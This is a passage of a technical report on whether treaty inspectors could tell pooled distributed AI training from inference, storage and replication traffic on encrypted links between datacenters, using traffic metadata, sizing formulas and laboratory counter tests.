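# Telling distributed AI training traffic from inference, storage and replication traffic on datacenter links

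## What datacenter links carry and what an inspector can see when it is encrypted

A datacenter link is a fiber connection, or leased capacity on one, between two separate computing sites. Cloud companies have run these links between their own datacenters for well over a decade, mostly to copy stored data, push out software and pass requests to whichever site can answer them. More recently they have begun using such links to make chips at several sites work as one AI cluster.

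That newer use complicates any agreement that limits how much computing power one site may hold. Suppose a developer builds two sites, each just under the limit, and runs fiber between them. Both sites comply, and the link is lawful because ordinary cloud business needs it. But if the chips at the two sites train one model together by exchanging updates over the link, which is called pooled training, the developer has the large cluster that the limit exists to prevent.

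An agreement could ban fast links between sites, but this would seriously harm everyone who depends on cloud services. A use-based link rule would instead permit commercial traffic and bar pooled training over the same fiber. The inspector, who checks whether the operator keeps the rules, would then have to tell the two apart. The operator, who runs the sites and links, can encrypt everything it sends, so the inspector can see only traffic metadata: byte counts, packet sizes, timing, direction and endpoints. How much of that metadata is available depends heavily on where the inspector monitors the traffic.

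Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that joins datacenter regions into large AI clusters, with 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, equivalent to 20,000 to 60,000 optical channels at 800 gigabits per second each. But Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes how the company extends AI clusters between datacenters with some of the same designs it developed for its general backbone. An inspector who looked only at the equipment might therefore find much the same hardware on a training link and a commercial one.

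### What a training run sends

For our purposes, a language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the software feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and computes a gradient. The gradient has one number per parameter, which shows whether increasing that parameter would raise or lower the error, and how strongly. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A training run repeats this many thousands of times, moving to the next batch each time.

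Data-parallel training saves time by splitting each batch among several groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model. The groups compute different gradients because they process different data, and the copies would drift apart if each group applied only its own. So before each update, the groups perform an all-reduce, an exchange that combines their gradients and gives every group the sum or average. Every copy then receives the same update and stays identical to the others.

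When training spans two sites, the chips can first add up gradients within each site over the local network. Only the two site totals then need to cross the link, one in each direction, at about the same time. In the simplest version, the link is idle while the chips compute the next step.

*Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "on-off" pattern, in which a few very large flows start and stop almost together, with little traffic in between. The four Huawei researchers wrote it as a problem statement for the IETF, which writes internet standards, and the draft expired in October 2025. The draft fairly describes why training traffic might be recognizable, but its numbers come from inside a cluster and only partly apply to a link between sites.

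The reason is that data parallelism is only one way to split a model. In tensor parallelism, chips share the arithmetic inside a single layer and exchange results constantly. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and sends its output to the next group. Fressancourt and colleagues cite an estimate that the first iteration of training a model they call GPT-3B on 32 chips produces about 85 gigabytes of tensor-parallel traffic, 1 gigabyte of pipeline traffic and 741 megabytes of data-parallel traffic. They also report that tensor parallelism tolerates delays of tens of microseconds, pipeline parallelism tens of milliseconds, and data parallelism several hundred milliseconds. Light takes roughly 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a link of a few kilometers is enough to reach the limit for tensor parallelism.

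A developer who trains across distant sites will therefore keep the tensor-parallel exchange inside each building and send one of the other two over the link. In that small example, the data-parallel share is under one percent of the total. An inspector on a long link would never see most of the traffic that dominates measurements inside a cluster. The inspector may not see the on-off rhythm either. The same draft notes that designers are trying to eliminate it because bursts fill network buffers and leave expensive capacity idle between them.

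Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through a run, together with whatever the training software needs to resume after a crash. A model with 405 billion parameters, at 4 bytes each, takes up 1,620 gigabytes before counting that extra state. An operator may well send a checkpoint to another site purely as a backup, which looks like one large burst in one direction on the link.

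### What serving and storage send

Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The model first processes the prompt and builds a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each piece of text processed so far. It then generates the answer one fragment at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing all the earlier text at each step. Some operators run these two stages on different machines, so the cache has to be sent from one to the other. This cache can be large, while prompts and answers are tiny by the standards of a datacenter link.

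Replication, which means copying stored data to another site for safety, speed or local access, is much older than any of this. Meta (2025) says it built a high-bandwidth backbone between its datacenters because it had to reproduce its whole software stack at each one to give users the same experience wherever they connected. Mandal (2015), at Google, listed copying content for fault tolerance as one of the reasons for a backbone separate from the internet-facing one.

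A link between two sites of a large cloud company may carry any of the following:

- Service traffic, the requests and replies among the programs behind a website or app, which lets a user at one site get an answer that depends on data at another.
- Replication, which protects data against the loss of a site and keeps copies near the people who use them.
- Remote storage access, for programs that read or write files at another site without keeping a copy.
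- New software, and the weights of finished models, on the way to the sites that will run them.
- Training data and checkpoints, which put material where the chips are and keep a run's progress safe.
- Inference traffic (prompts, answers, sometimes KV caches), which lets spare chips at one site serve users of another.
- Rollouts, meaning output that a model generates during reinforcement learning. One site can produce them and another can score them and update the weights, after which fresh weights travel back to the first.
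- Synchronization traffic: gradients, weights or weight differences that keep copies of a model in agreement while it trains.

The last item is the clear case of pooled training, and the rollout arrangement comes close to it. Several of the others share its most obvious features. A set of weights is the same size whether it is sent out for serving or for training. Traffic unrelated to training can also be bursty. In 2015, long before anyone pooled datacenters to train language models, Mandal described Google's traffic between datacenters as bursty and bulky, without the smooth daily rhythm of user traffic. *B4*, sliu583's reading notes on Google's paper about that network, lists its traffic in order of increasing volume: user-data copies, remote storage access and large data pushes that synchronize state across datacenters. The heaviest load was therefore already a kind of synchronization,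 though unrelated to gradients.

AI has also added to commercial traffic between datacenters. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that training jobs at Meta require moving massive amounts of data between regions. Some of that traffic may just be training data sent to a job that runs entirely at one site.

### Where an inspector could stand

Fressancourt and colleagues point out that training among a few datacenters can run entirely over private lines under one company's control. An inspector therefore cannot rely on monitoring public internet exchanges and needs access either to the line or to something at its ends.

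Operators can also encrypt at several levels at once. A program encrypts its own messages, a gateway wraps the resulting packets in an encrypted tunnel, the Ethernet port encrypts each frame, and the optical equipment encrypts the entire stream. An outside observer sees only what the outermost layer leaves exposed. Moving the observation point one device inward can remove a layer and greatly change what the observer sees.

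#### The fiber

A tap on the fiber is attractive because it diverts a little of the light without touching the operator's computers. Whether it is useful depends on the optical transport network (OTN), the most common system for carrying data over long-distance fiber. ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025), from the United Nations body that sets the OTN standards, describes a signal made of fixed-length frames sent back to back. On a 100-gigabit line, a new 16,320-byte frame starts every 1.168 microseconds, however much data the customer sends. When there are no packets to carry, the equipment fills the space with idle frames or, typically at 100 gigabits per second and above, idle blocks, which the receiver recognizes and discards.

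A constant frame rate hides the load only if encryption covers the idle filler along with the data. The format is public, so anyone with a tap on an unencrypted line can identify the filler, subtract it, and recover both the volume and the bursts. The same is true of ordinary Ethernet over fiber, where the transmitter sends idle characters between packets and the light never stops. FlexOsec, the link security in the newer generation of OTN interfaces, encrypts the whole payload area of each frame with 256-bit AES, so nobody without the key can tell an idle block from a piece of a gradient.

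A tap on a fiber under OTN encryption shows neither volume nor bursts, because the line carries a steady stream of frames and their payload area is encrypted, as ITU-T describes. Banz (2024), in *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption?*, goes further and claims that optical encryption conceals "all metadata" from an eavesdropper. Banz writes for Adva Network Security, which sells this equipment, and the claim is slightly too strong. FlexOsec leaves the frame's overhead unencrypted, and the overhead has fields for the source and destination access points and for how the operator has divided up the capacity. An inspector could learn which two pieces of equipment the line connects and how much capacity the operator has set aside, but nothing about how that capacity is used.

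FlexOsec protects a single span, from one piece of network equipment to the next. A long route may pass through switches or regenerators that decrypt the signal and encrypt it again, and an inspector at one of those sites might see the signal without its optical encryption. The inspector could not count on this, because ITU-T's *Optical transport network security* (2021) covers protection at various OTN layers, and an operator who encrypted at a layer that runs from end to end would leave no such gap.

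#### The Ethernet port

The optical equipment connects to a router, usually over Ethernet. The standard encryption for this connection is MACsec, which companies including Amazon and Microsoft use on their long-distance links. MACsec encrypts each Ethernet frame separately and sends it on with as little delay as possible. *MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2020), a draft text for an amendment to the standard, explains that this design leaves the source and destination addresses unchanged and lets an observer follow the sizes, timing and frequency of the frames. IEEE, the engineering association that develops the Ethernet standards, said it started the amendment because observers can connect addresses, frame sizes and timing with the applications in use even though they cannot read the data.

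On a link encrypted with MACsec, an inspector could see when a burst starts, how long it lasts, how much data it carries and whether an equal burst runs the other way. This visibility comes from MACsec itself, so it applies to links between sites as well as those inside a building. Seaman notes that a single protected hop can stretch across a telephone company's network.

MACsec leaves Ethernet addresses visible, but they often give an inspector little help because they belong to shared devices such as routers. On a link between two sites, every frame may carry the same pair of addresses, one for the border router at each end. The inspector then sees only the link's total traffic and cannot use the addresses to separate gradients, backups and search queries. The operator can hide even this total with IEEE's *MAC Privacy protection* (2023), a finished amendment that lets a sender bundle and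 pad frames, though this adds some delay and reduces efficiency.

If MACsec is the outermost layer, a tap on the fiber gives the same information as a tap at the port. If the operator also encrypts the optical layer, the inspector needs to tap the cable between the router and the optical encryptor, which is normally inside the operator's building.

#### The internet-protocol tunnel

Many companies connect sites through IPsec, a family of protocols that encrypts internet packets. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) defines its main format. In tunnel mode, a gateway at one site encrypts each whole packet, including its original addresses, and adds a new header that shows only the two gateways' addresses. The gateway leaves two other fields unencrypted: an index the receiver uses to find the right keys and settings, and a sequence number that increases with each packet.

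An observer outside the tunnel can therefore see the gateways' addresses, the size and timing of every packet and a rough packet count, but not the addresses of the machines behind the gateways. If an operator sets up a separate tunnel for each service, the observer can also use the index to sort packets into groups, though not to tell what each group is for. In IPsec's transport mode, two machines encrypt directly to each other and their own addresses remain readable.

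Kent claims only "limited" protection against traffic analysis for all this. By Kent's account, the protection generally works when a tunnel hides the true endpoints and carries enough traffic to mask any individual stream. A large pooled training run could easily be the largest stream on the link, which might leave too little other traffic to mask it. Hopps, in *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, warns that the shape and timing of encrypted traffic can still reveal information, and specifies an optional tunnel that sends packets of one size at a constant rate.

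Packet size is probably the least useful visible feature, because bulk transfers of every kind tend to fill packets to the maximum size, whether they carry gradients or photos.

#### The operator's flow records

Routers can log a flow record for each stream that passes through them, giving its endpoints, start time, duration and size. A router placed before the tunnel's entrance logs the original addresses, which the tunnel hides from outside observers. With these records, an inspector could notice that the same few hundred machines at one site always exchange traffic with the same few hundred at the other, and that their streams all start together, as one would expect of an all-reduce.

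These logs lose fine timing. If two machines keep one connection open for days and send a burst through it every few seconds, the log may show one long flow, or several records whose length depends on the router's reporting timer, instead of the separate bursts. Many routers also examine only a sample of packets, though this hardly matters for flows this large. The bigger worry is that the operator keeps the logs and assigns the addresses in them. It could leave records out, or route the traffic through a relay so that the machines at the two sites never appear to exchange traffic directly.

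#### Counters on the machines

Network cards and switch ports keep running totals of the bytes and packets they send and receive. Encryption doesn't affect these totals, since the machine has to count its own traffic to work. How much the totals reveal depends on how often someone reads them. Google Cloud, which spreads AI workloads across several campuses, reports that conventional monitoring at 30-second intervals usually misses very short bursts, so it uses sub-millisecond measurements to find them.

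Infrequent counter readings can hide bursts of traffic. If a 400-gigabit port sends at full speed for 3 seconds and then sits idle for 27, a counter read every 30 seconds gives an average of 40 gigabits per second, the same as for a steady backup at that rate. These counters also don't record where the traffic went. An inspector would need readings from both sites, taken with synchronized clocks, to connect a burst at one with a burst at the other.

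### What is visible from each point

The table assumes that the operator has not added padding or constant-rate sending on top of the encryption named.

| Observation point | Volume | Timing and bursts | Packet sizes | Endpoints | Operator's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber, with OTN encryption of the whole payload area | No, only the line's fixed rate | No | No | Equipment at each end of the line | Not needed for a tap outside the site |
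| Fiber or Ethernet port, with MACsec outermost | Yes, for the whole link | Yes | Yes | Ethernet addresses, often just two routers | Needed if the port is inside the site |
| IPsec tunnel between gateways, seen from outside | Yes, per tunnel | Yes | Yes, with slight padding | The two gateways | Needed if optical encryption lies on top |
| IPsec between individual machines | Yes, per pair of machines | Yes | Yes, with slight padding | The machines themselves | Needed if optical encryption lies on top |
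| Flow records from before the tunnel | Yes, per stream | Start and duration only | Average at best | The machines, as the operator has addressed them | Always needed |
| Counters on machines and ports | Yes, per port | As fine as the reading interval | Average at best | The machine or port, without its partner | Always needed |

Detection from metadata therefore requires either the operator's cooperation or access to the cable between the border router and the optical encryptor. At the capacity Meta reports for a pair of regions, an inspector could have tens of thousands of channels to watch there. The inspector could not treat optical encryption as a sign of guilt, because companies have good reason to fear wiretaps on long fibers, and Banz recommends such encryption for links between datacenters. An agreement that relied on metadata would have to specify the observation point before the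 operator chose its equipment.

Flow records and counters from a cooperating operator provide the most detail, but the inspector has to trust the operator to report them accurately. A tap on the cable could partly check them, because the bytes crossing the cable should match the recorded totals after allowing for headers and sampling. A large shortfall in the recorded totals would show that records were missing, but this check would not detect a flow that the operator had mislabeled.

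## Calculating how much traffic training and inference should produce

Total traffic volume is the simplest thing an inspector can measure on a datacenter link, unless optical encryption or padding hides it. Several proposals for verifying AI agreements are based on the assumption that training moves vastly more data than inference, so a byte count might tell them apart. This assumption comes from calculations using a few published figures, most of which describe machines inside one cluster.

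### The sizing formula

When two sites train one model with data parallelism, each exchange sends one number per parameter in each direction:

bytes per exchange = parameters × bytes per value

If the sites exchange once every H training steps, where H is the synchronization interval, the average rate in each direction is:

average rate = parameters × bytes per value ÷ (step time × H)

*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) gives the same scaling for data-parallel traffic inside a cluster. Chips there often pass gradients around a ring, with each of N participants sending 2(N − 1)/N copies of the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works this out for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 chips. The gradient is 140 gigabytes, and each chip sends about 275 gigabytes. With two participants the factor is 1, so each site sends and receives one full copy.

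The number of model copies inside each site doesn't affect traffic on the link if only the site totals cross it. Adding more sites doesn't change the traffic per link much either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across a ring of 23 sites, in which each link carries 22/23 of a copy in each direction.

Step time depends on how much arithmetic a step needs. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses a typical figure of six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A larger model sends more bytes per exchange but also takes longer over each step. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the two effects cancel:

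average rate = bytes per value × operations per second ÷ (6 × tokens per batch × H)

This version suits an inspector, who would need to know the two sites' combined computing power anyway but may not know the model's size. Doubling the batch halves the traffic. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, produce more traffic for the same amount of arithmetic because the sites still have to synchronize all the parameters. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion per token, a ratio that multiplies the rate by about 18.

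### A trillion-parameter example

If a model has a trillion parameters and the sites exchange 2 bytes per parameter, each exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, in each direction. If each step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange at every step, the link carries an average of 1.6 terabits per second each way.

If each site instead trains alone for 100 steps between exchanges, the same 2 terabytes cross the link every 1,000 seconds, and the average falls to 16 gigabits per second. If the sites also round each value to 4 bits, each exchange shrinks to half a terabyte and the average falls to 4 gigabits per second. Together, these changes reduce average traffic by a factor of 400 without changing the model's size or the number of chips.

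The 4-bit figure is realistic, although there is little evidence on how few bits a large run can use. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites that exchange updates over long-distance fiber. On a toy model with 22,000 parameters, a 5-bit code raised the final error by 0.4 percent and a 4-bit code by 1.8 percent. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated even 1 bit per value, but only early in training. Reddy concludes that training needs somewhere between 1 and 5 bits per value. For the trillion-parameter model with H at 100, that range corresponds to 1 to 5 gigabits per second. The scaling factors in Reddy's format add about a quarter of a bit per value.

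All these figures are averages, and the link's capacity can be much larger. In Epoch AI's example, a model of 72 trillion parameters trains in steps of about 5 seconds over links of 6 petabits per second. The exchange in each step is about 1.15 petabits and takes about 190 milliseconds to send, so the average traffic is about 4 percent of capacity. Epoch AI chose such fast links to keep the chips from waiting. An inspector who estimated training traffic from the capacity of these links would overestimate it by a factor of about 25.

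An ordinary storage job that copies one petabyte to another site over a day averages 8 × 10^15 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds, or about 93 gigabits per second. That is about a seventeenth of the rate for training that exchanges at every step, but nearly six times the rate with H at 100, and 23 times the rate with H at 100 and 4-bit values.

### The DeepSeek-R1 calculation

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) makes the clearest recent argument that training and inference traffic differ enormously. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3. At 2 bytes per value, the model's gradients total 1.342 terabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a 10-second step, count both the data sent and the data received, and get 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11.

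For inference, they assume that each GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second at 2 bytes per token. A serving node of 72 GPUs then needs about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second, which they round to 10^6, so training would need about 100,000 times as much communication as text inference.

Before rounding, the calculated training traffic is 2.68 × 10^11 bytes per second, or 1.34 × 10^11 (about 1.07 terabits per second) in each direction. The calculated inference traffic is 1.44 × 10^6 bytes per second. The ratio of training to inference traffic is about 186,000 if training traffic is counted in both directions, and 93,000 if it is counted in only one.

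The inputs are reasonable too. The DeepSeek-V3 report gives 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 GPUs, and Epoch AI gives the maximum batch as 63 million tokens. Together they imply a step of about 20 seconds, which would halve the training figure but not change its order of magnitude. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own GPUs handle up to 9,213 tokens per second when reading prompts and average 1,850 when writing answers. The assumed 10,000 therefore overestimates inference throughput, at least for that hardware.

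Comparing one copy of a model in training with one serving node is misleading for a link between sites, because extra copies inside a site don't add to the gradient traffic, but every extra serving node can add requests. If a site with 100,000 GPUs serves users who all connect through the other site, and each GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second, the prompts and answers add up to 2 gigabytes per second, or 16 gigabits per second. That is a hundredth of the training rate for a trillion-parameter model with an exchange at every step, and equal to the rate with an exchange every 100 steps (H = 100).

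This comparison is deliberately unfavorable to detection. It assumes that every request crosses the link and that every GPU runs at the higher of DeepSeek's two speeds. At the answer-writing speed, the total would be about 3 gigabits per second. It also assumes that a training step still takes 10 seconds. For a step on a dense trillion-parameter model to take that long, two sites with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs each, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would need batches of about 130 million tokens. With smaller batches, the sites would exchange data more often, and the gap between training and inference traffic would widen again. Still, the 100,000-fold ratio for a serving node doesn't hold for a whole site.

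| Traffic on the link | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter training, exchange at every step | 1.6 Tbit/s each way |
| DeepSeek-R1-sized training, exchange at every step | 1.07 Tbit/s each way |
| Storage copy of one petabyte per day | 93 Gbit/s one way |
| Trillion-parameter training, H of 100 | 16 Gbit/s each way |
| Text requests and answers for 100,000 GPUs | Up to 16 Gbit/s, both ways combined |
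| Trillion-parameter training, H of 100 and 4-bit values | 4 Gbit/s each way |
| Text requests and answers for 72 GPUs | 11.5 Mbit/s, both ways combined |

### Limits that earlier proposals drew from the gap

Before DeepSeek-R1 was released, Scher and Thiergart applied the same reasoning to Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They imagined dividing a datacenter into pods of 128 GPUs, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods, so that each pod could serve users but could not join a large training run.

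Llama's gradients take up about 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and a training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, Scher and Thiergart used Meta's reported speed of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 per second for a pod. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000, so a pod needs 85 kilobytes per second. Training would therefore produce about 1.5 million times as much traffic per pod as inference.

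Scher and Thiergart did not set their limit from that ratio because they expected an evader to use low-communication training. They guessed that such training could exchange data a hundred times less often and send a hundred times less each time, which would reduce the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) would still slow the run about a hundredfold while leaving room for inference. By their estimate, the usable ratio was therefore about 150, four orders of magnitude smaller than the original. They call the adjustment for low-communication training rough and a large source of error.

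Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. If each group of layers passes 5,000 values per token to the next over a 1 megabit per second link, the model could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

A datacenter link could not work under a limit anywhere near this low. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing short periods of full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. On a link between sites, one of those periods could carry many exchanges, and an ordinary backup would need full speed all the time.

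Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a similar limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between nodes. Their own estimate for a busy 72-GPU node is 11.5 megabits per second, slightly above the top of that range. They would let an operator negotiate a higher limit if its inference needed one.

A third threshold is more relevant to separate sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second partly because it is faster than internet connections outside datacenters.

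With H at 100, both rates in the trillion-parameter example are below 25 gigabits per second. A developer who spread each exchange evenly over the 1,000 seconds could keep the link under the threshold. The last part of the definition would still cover the two sites, but to apply it an inspector would have to know what the sites are doing together, which is what the inspector is trying to find out.

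The draft also lets its technical body restrict bandwidth and latency between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Scher and colleagues base this option on "the algorithms of 2025", and a bandwidth limit works only while nobody gets much better at training with less communication. Another article of the draft would restrict research on distributed training that could work outside monitored facilities.

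### The assumptions behind the gap

The large ratios are calculated for full-weight pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and every parameter changes. Some other kinds of training send much less data. LoRA, for example, trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. If the sites in the trillion-parameter example trained 1 percent as many values, they would average 16 gigabits per second even with an exchange at every step.

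Reinforcement learning is a bigger exception, because it uses much of its computing power to generate rollouts, which are text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their argument applies mainly to full-weight pretraining and leave reinforcement learning and LoRA for later work. Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in its planned run to go to rollouts and synthetic data in practice. If one site generated that text and another did the training, sending the text would produce little more traffic than sending ordinary answers to users, though the training site would also have to send back updated weights from time to time.

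The weakest assumption is that an exchange happens at every step, because the developer chooses H, the number of steps between exchanges, and doubling H halves the traffic rate. Streaming DiLoCo, a low-communication method, cuts bandwidth about 100-fold with 4-bit values, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter run with H at 30 in which no participant's upload speed exceeded 110 megabits per second. An inspector therefore can't assume that H = 1 is normal for a developer with a reason to stay under a limit.

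Adjusting H doesn't reduce traffic for a developer who splits the model itself between sites. In pipeline parallelism, every token's intermediate results must cross the link during every step. Llama 3.1 405B processed about 2.6 million tokens per second in training, and each layer passes on 16,384 values per token. At 2 bytes per value, a single cut through the model would send about 85 gigabytes per second forward and an equal volume of gradients back. This is the same order of magnitude as the 131 gigabytes per second for data parallelism, and the developer could reduce it only by compressing the values, making the model narrower or processing fewer tokens.

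The inference calculation counts only text. A one-megabyte image is as large as 500,000 tokens at 2 bytes each, so a service that sends pictures or video can need far more bandwidth than a chatbot with the same number of users. The calculation also leaves out any KV caches that cross the link.

Finally, the calculation assumes that each serving site holds whole copies of the model. If an operator split Llama between two sites for inference, the link would carry about 33 kilobytes of intermediate results per token instead of 17 bits of text. A pod reading 40,000 prompt tokens per second would then need 1.3 gigabytes per second, about 15,000 times the text-only figure. This assumption is safer than the others because most operators have little reason to split a model between sites. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can hold and serve eight copies of a trillion-parameter model.

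### What volume can rule out

A low reading tells an inspector more than a high one. Turned around, the sizing formula gives the largest model that a given amount of traffic could keep synchronized:

largest model = average rate × step time × H ÷ size of each value

Suppose a link averages 1 gigabit per second each way over a month, and a training step takes 10 seconds. If the sites exchange 16-bit values at every step, they can synchronize a model of at most 625 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If they exchange 4-bit values every 100 steps (H = 100), the maximum rises to 250 billion, and at H = 500 it is 1.25 trillion. An inspector who measures this traffic would therefore calculate a different maximum model size depending on the training method assumed.

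An inspector can therefore use traffic volume to rule out training that needs more data than the link carried, but has to assume the developer used the method that sends the least data and would still work at that scale. The developer can also lower the data rate by accepting slower training, since doubling the time per step halves the rate. A monthly total is still more robust than a peak speed reading, because spreading an exchange over a longer period doesn't reduce the number of bytes.

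High traffic doesn't establish that a link is carrying training, because storage can produce as much. At 1.6 terabits per second, a link carries about 17 petabytes a day each way. A small company that leases a line for backups would be unlikely to have that much data to copy, but a large cloud company plausibly could. Meta's links between AI regions start at 16 petabits per second, so the trillion-parameter run with an exchange at every step would use an average of one ten-thousandth of that capacity.

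Much the same problem arises on a smaller link when the developer exchanges less often. If an operator declares a backup of one petabyte per day, a pooled run with H at 100 and 4-bit values would raise traffic in the backup's direction from 93 to 97 gigabits per second. The inspector would have to know the size of the backup to within about 4 percent to notice the increase. The same 4 gigabits per second would be much easier to see in the other direction, where the backup sends almost nothing.

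## Laboratory tests of telling training from inference by network counters

The traffic rates calculated so far assume that real machines behave as the formulas predict, and they don't show whether an alarm could pick out training without also flagging permitted work. A few laboratory experiments bear on both questions. Most used a handful of machines on a local network, running one workload at a time, so they are better evidence of what training traffic looks like on its own than of whether an inspector could find it on a busy datacenter link.

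### The two-node experiment

After their DeepSeek-R1 calculation, Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a test on two machines, or nodes, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each node had two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the nodes. A small program on each node exported the network card's byte and packet counts, and a database recorded them every 15 seconds. Their graphs show averages over five minutes, or about 20 readings.

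The prohibited activity was training two language models: Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and a small Mixtral mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used fully sharded data parallelism, which saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each GPU. The GPUs must fetch the missing slices from one another during every step and then combine their gradients, so the nodes exchange more data than in ordinary data parallelism.

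The permitted activity was inference with three trained models. Llama 2 70B answered text prompts, Stable Diffusion XL generated 1024-by-1024-pixel images, and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Training, exchange at every step | 1 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, exchange every 500 steps | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
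| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |

Training therefore produced about 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. This is close to the ratio Sarbakysh and Moskvin had calculated for DeepSeek-R1, but the agreement is partly luck, because inference traffic depends on how many requests the experimenters choose to send.

They set one alarm to go off when traffic exceeds 1 megabyte per second and another to go off when more than 2 gigabytes cross in an hour. The second is meant to catch an operator who evades the first by timing short bursts to fall between readings. It is also stricter over long periods, since 2 gigabytes per hour averages only 0.56 megabytes per second.

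Ordinary training traffic was at least 1,000 times the first alarm's 1-megabyte threshold. DiLoCo was a harder test because it reduces communication by having each node train alone for many steps before the nodes combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and occasional spikes replaced the continuous stream. These spikes were still at least 150 times the threshold, so they triggered the alarm.

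Spreading out the exchanges would not have hidden the DiLoCo run. At 2 gigabytes per second, the original 10 terabytes would take about 5,000 seconds to send. If the DiLoCo run lasted about as long, its 100 gigabytes would average 20 megabytes per second, still 20 times the threshold. Even low-communication training is easy to detect between two nodes that otherwise exchange almost nothing.

The run is weaker evidence that an inspector could recognize DiLoCo by the regular timing of its exchanges. If the spikes are five-minute averages like the other figures, each spike represents 45 to 60 gigabytes, and the whole run may have included only about two exchanges. Two exchanges would be enough to test an alarm based on traffic volume, but too few to establish a regular pattern.

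### Why the gap was so wide

The training runs had to use both nodes, while each inference model fit on one. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and each node had 160 gigabytes of GPU memory. The inference traffic between nodes was little more than requests and results, so low readings were to be expected.

A model too large for one node would have produced much more traffic. Splitting Llama 3.1 405B between machines sends about 33 kilobytes per token, so about 30 tokens per second would set off the 1-megabyte alarm. Leaving out such models matters mainly inside a cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also left out inference optimizations such as KV caching, which could add traffic to a datacenter link.

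The image results came closest to a false alarm. At one request every two seconds, traffic peaked at 70 percent of the rate threshold. A service that sustained this peak for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm, and a commercial image service would handle far more requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting the threshold according to the expected number of requests and the size of the results. They chose their own thresholds mainly by looking at graphs of these same runs, so the experiment doesn't measure the false alarm rate for workloads they hadn't seen.

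One permitted activity, loading a model onto a node, exceeded the threshold. At 1 megabyte per second, the 140 gigabytes of Llama 2 70B would take 39 hours to transfer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, measuring total traffic over a longer period, or sending weights through a server that the inspector trusts. They also note that loading a model, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. An inspector could use this difference on a datacenter link, as long as no other large transfer was running the opposite way.

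The larger problem is that the experimental link carried no other traffic, such as backups, storage requests or database copies. The petabyte-per-day backup from the earlier calculations would send about 42 terabytes per hour, over 20,000 times the hourly threshold. On a link carrying that backup, both alarms would sound all day whether or not anyone was training a model.

Adjusting the threshold for the size of a site doesn't solve this. If the inspector allows 1 megabyte per second for every two-GPU node, the total allowance for a site with 100,000 GPUs is 50 gigabytes, or 400 gigabits, per second. The trillion-parameter run that exchanges at every step would exceed this, at 1.6 terabits per second. But the same run with an exchange every 100 steps averages 16 gigabits per second, which would fit even if each node had eight GPUs and the allowance fell to 100 gigabits per second. DiLoCo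 failed to stay under the threshold in the laboratory because the limit applied to one pair of nodes, while a limit for a whole site has to leave room for the permitted traffic of thousands.

### Bursts and sampling

Training can be recognized by the rhythm of its traffic as well as the volume. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024) measured this rhythm in detail in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, on four computers without GPUs connected to one 100-gigabit switch, and recorded the packets with nanosecond timestamps.

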